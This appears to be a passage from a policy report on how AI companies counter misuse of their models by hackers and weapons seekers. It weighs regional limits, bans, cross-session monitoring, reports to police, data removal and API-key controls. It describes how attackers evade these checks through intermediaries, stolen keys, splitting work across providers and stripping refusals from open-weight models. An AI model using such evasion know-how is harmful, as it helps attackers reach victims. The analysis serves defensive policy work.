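Regional limits are easy to get around through an intermediary. The platform behind the chikungunya request served life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. Resellers of stolen keys also help customers get around the limits. The limits still make access harder and may discourage people who are only curious, but they also exclude honest students and researchers because of where they live. Identity checks particularly burden dissidents and journalists, who may have good reasons to stay anonymous.

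A ban ends one account's access, and the attacker may also lose saved work. The 832 accounts in Guru and colleagues' study were all banned, but the study did not measure how many of the people behind them came back. At least one attacker in Anthropic's later cases returned within days. A ban also doesn't take back anything the user has already copied, such as the Yemeni cell's simulation software.

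Bans probably work best against people who have only one account and little money. Someone using stolen API keys expects to lose them regularly and buys more. Banning a stolen key may most inconvenience its rightful owner, whose own software stops working until they replace it.

### Monitoring across sessions

A single request often looks harmless. An attacker might ask on separate days for programs that list user accounts, copy files and compress them. A system administrator could ask for all three, but they look like data theft when the same user also provides a list of unrelated companies.

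OpenAI has expanded its monitoring of high-risk users to include more context from across their conversations. Anthropic is developing signals to identify people who let AI agents carry out many steps of an attack unsupervised. These signals matter because a list of the techniques a user employs may not reveal how dangerous that user is, as the GTG-1002 case showed.

This kind of monitoring suits campaigns that last for days or weeks, whatever the motive. It could catch a hacktivist attacking 42 organisations or an extortion crew exporting one customer database after another. It is less useful against someone who asks a few questions about a weapon and then stops. If an attacker divides the work among several companies' models, each company sees only part of the pattern.

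*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes monitoring that aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. An alert that fast might have interrupted the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, who took about three hours to get from one stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems. However, OpenAI built the system to watch for misbehaviour by its own models rather than by customers. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing required.

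Monitoring also affects privacy, because a company has to keep and analyse conversations to find patterns, and most of those conversations come from people who have done nothing wrong. Lawyers, doctors and political campaigners have good reasons to worry about who can read those records.

### Reports to authorities

Anthropic says it shared intelligence about the cases in its September 2026 report with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. Unlike a ban, sharing intelligence can lead to the arrest of the person behind the account. It can also help victims, because a company that learns of a break-in can reset its passwords before the intruder returns, even if nobody identifies the intruder.

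An AI company's report to police is most useful when officers can reach the suspect. Dutch, Spanish and German police have arrested suspected members of criminal groups, though no public evidence shows that an AI company's information led to those arrests. Russian intelligence officers working from Moscow face much less risk of arrest. For a lone attacker planning violence, a report might be the only safeguard that matters, because the person may need no further help from the model.

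Wrongly reporting a user to the police can do more damage than wrongly refusing a request. A refused user loses a few minutes, but a user the police wrongly suspect could lose a job or have their home searched. The danger is greater for political activists if the authorities are hostile to their cause. Companies therefore have good reason to require stronger evidence for a report than for a refusal.

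### Removing dangerous material from training data

A developer can also try to make a model less useful to attackers by leaving material about cyberattacks or weapons out of its training data. This will probably only partly work against hacking, because a model that programs well may be able to work out much of what was left out.

Removing data has a clear advantage over refusals because it does not depend on the company controlling how people use the model. It probably hinders beginners most, because a skilled attacker can supply some of the missing knowledge. It also weakens the model for everyone, including a hospital's security team as well as an extortion crew. A company can give verified defenders a model that refuses less, but it cannot easily add knowledge that the model never learned.

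### Should companies watch behaviour or identity?

Anthropic's evidence gives some support for concentrating on behaviour. In the study of 832 accounts, the number of techniques an attacker used explained only about 7% of the variation in risk scores, and technical skill explained little more. Scores did not clearly differ between people who used the chatbot, an API key or a coding tool. About 80% of the attackers misused Claude Code, but restricting it would mostly have hurt ordinary programmers.

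The tasks people requested were more revealing. The accounts with the highest risk scores were three to five times as likely as the others to use Claude for tasks such as stealing stored passwords or packing up collected data. Common activities such as writing phishing emails appeared about equally often among the highest- and lowest-risk attackers. The scoring gave extra weight to harmful activities, which explains part of this pattern, but a company can observe these activities without knowing who the user is.

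Stolen access is another reason to watch how accounts behave. A company that trusts an account because a respected firm owns it will also trust a thief who uses the firm's key. A sudden change in what the account does may be the first sign of the theft. Watching behaviour is also fairer to honest users in countries that companies treat as suspicious.

The opposing argument is that some harmful work looks exactly like ordinary work. Comparing prices for magnetic sensors seems innocent unless one knows that the buyer works for a Moscow design bureau and is trying to avoid trade controls. Some of the biological research linked to state institutions also looked ordinary. In such cases, the user's employer, funding or location may be the only evidence of possible misuse.

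Affiliation is weak evidence by itself. Anthropic found that most of the research linked to states it considers adversarial was ordinary civilian science. Blocking every institution linked to those states would stop a few dangerous projects and many harmless ones. Using affiliation to identify hacktivists would be worse, because the company would have to collect information about its customers' political opinions. A leak of those records could expose people much as the French-speaking hacktivist did.

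Companies use both behaviour and identity as evidence. Anthropic has a verification programme because defenders and attackers can behave identically. Companies could sensibly use behaviour to decide when to investigate an account, and identity when the behaviour has two plausible explanations. Identity may need to count for more in biology than in hacking, because a company cannot wait for a series of failed attempts if the first success could kill thousands of people.

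### What open-weight models leave uncovered

Developers can't use account checks, bans or monitoring to stop people who run open-weight models on their own computers. These users may also be able to remove a model's trained refusals. Google warns that a leak of its own models' weights could likewise let people remove safeguards.

Removing dangerous training data is one of the few protections that still have some effect after attackers download a model. Attackers could weaken this protection by training the model further on their own material, which a state or a wealthy gang could afford more easily than a volunteer.

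Large open-weight models need expensive hardware, so many people use them through *inference providers*, companies that host models and charge for access. These companies can look for misuse and block accounts if they choose to. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of proposals from October 2026, recommends that governments require inference providers, as well as developers and users, to secure the systems they control. Such a rule would cover hacktivists and beginners who rent access, but it would do little about a state agency with its own data centre.

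Open-weight models also influence how strict other companies are. When Google decides whether a release is safe enough, it can consider that rival models offer the same capability with fewer safeguards, so its own release would add little risk. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every developer follows it, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them. Anthropic gives a similar reason for separating what it promises to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

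The best open-weight models are some months behind the strongest closed ones, so safeguards on the closed models can delay an attacker's access to new abilities even if they cannot prevent it. OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window", a brief chance for organisations to fix their systems before powerful hacking tools are widely available. The delay is valuable only if organisations use it to make those fixes, and the smallest are likely to need help.

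### Protecting keys and reducing ransom income

Stolen keys weaken most safeguards that depend on knowing the customer. Key owners can do a lot to limit the problem by keeping keys out of published code, setting spending limits and replacing keys regularly. One key that the ShinyHunters affiliates stole worked for about three weeks. If a spending alert had led the owner to cancel it after two days, the attackers would have lost about 90% of that time, although they might have had other keys ready.

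AI companies could set a low default spending limit on new API keys, which owners could then raise. Some legitimate programs would stop unexpectedly when they reached the limit. The limits would affect every type of attacker that relies on stolen keys, but probably hacktivists and beginners most, since gangs and governments can more easily pay for access.

Cutting ransom income is more selective, because it affects only attackers who want money. Good backups and advice from experienced negotiators can make it easier for victims to refuse to pay. A legal ban on payments might reduce income further, but it could leave a hospital unable to recover its patients' records.

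Measures that reduce ransom payments would not deter a hacktivist who wants to publish the data or a spy who wants to keep the theft secret. They would remove one reason for a hybrid group like FunkSec to attack, but the group would still gain publicity. A government that judged its policy only by total ransom payments could miss an increase in political leaks as those payments fell.

### Targets that criminals pass over

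Political parties, charities and small utilities have often relied on being unattractive to criminals. This never gave them much protection against politically motivated attackers, and AI weakens it further. Anthropic argues that unusual and obscure systems no longer provide safety, because an intruder can use a model to understand them quickly. In its proposals, OpenAI also cites old problems such as insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance.

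Financial measures of risk tend to rank these organisations last. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a refugee charity and a retailer each have a 5% chance of a serious break-in next year. The charity would lose $40,000 and the retailer $4 million, so their expected losses are $2,000 and $200,000. A government that allocates help by expected loss would protect the retailer, even if the charity's files could reveal where 20,000 refugees live.

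The cheapest way to protect many small organisations may be through their shared suppliers. The French-speaking hacktivist stole records from a platform for managing political campaigns, and the Rassemblement national lost members' data through a membership tool. One security review of such a supplier could benefit every party that uses it. Parties may also accept such a review more readily than direct help from the government, which an opposition party might not want inside its systems.

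Small utilities mostly need basic security measures, such as setting strong passwords and disconnecting industrial equipment from the internet. These would stop many intrusions like those of the pro-Russia collectives, whether or not the attackers used AI. Staff who have practised running the equipment by hand can also limit the damage when an attacker gets in.

The protection a target needs depends on the attacker's motive. A business facing opportunistic criminals may only need to be harder to break into than its neighbours, because the criminals will move on to someone else. A political party targeted for its views can't count on that, and may face the same attacker for months. It can at least reduce the data attackers could steal by deleting the records of former members and donors once it no longer has a legal reason to keep them.
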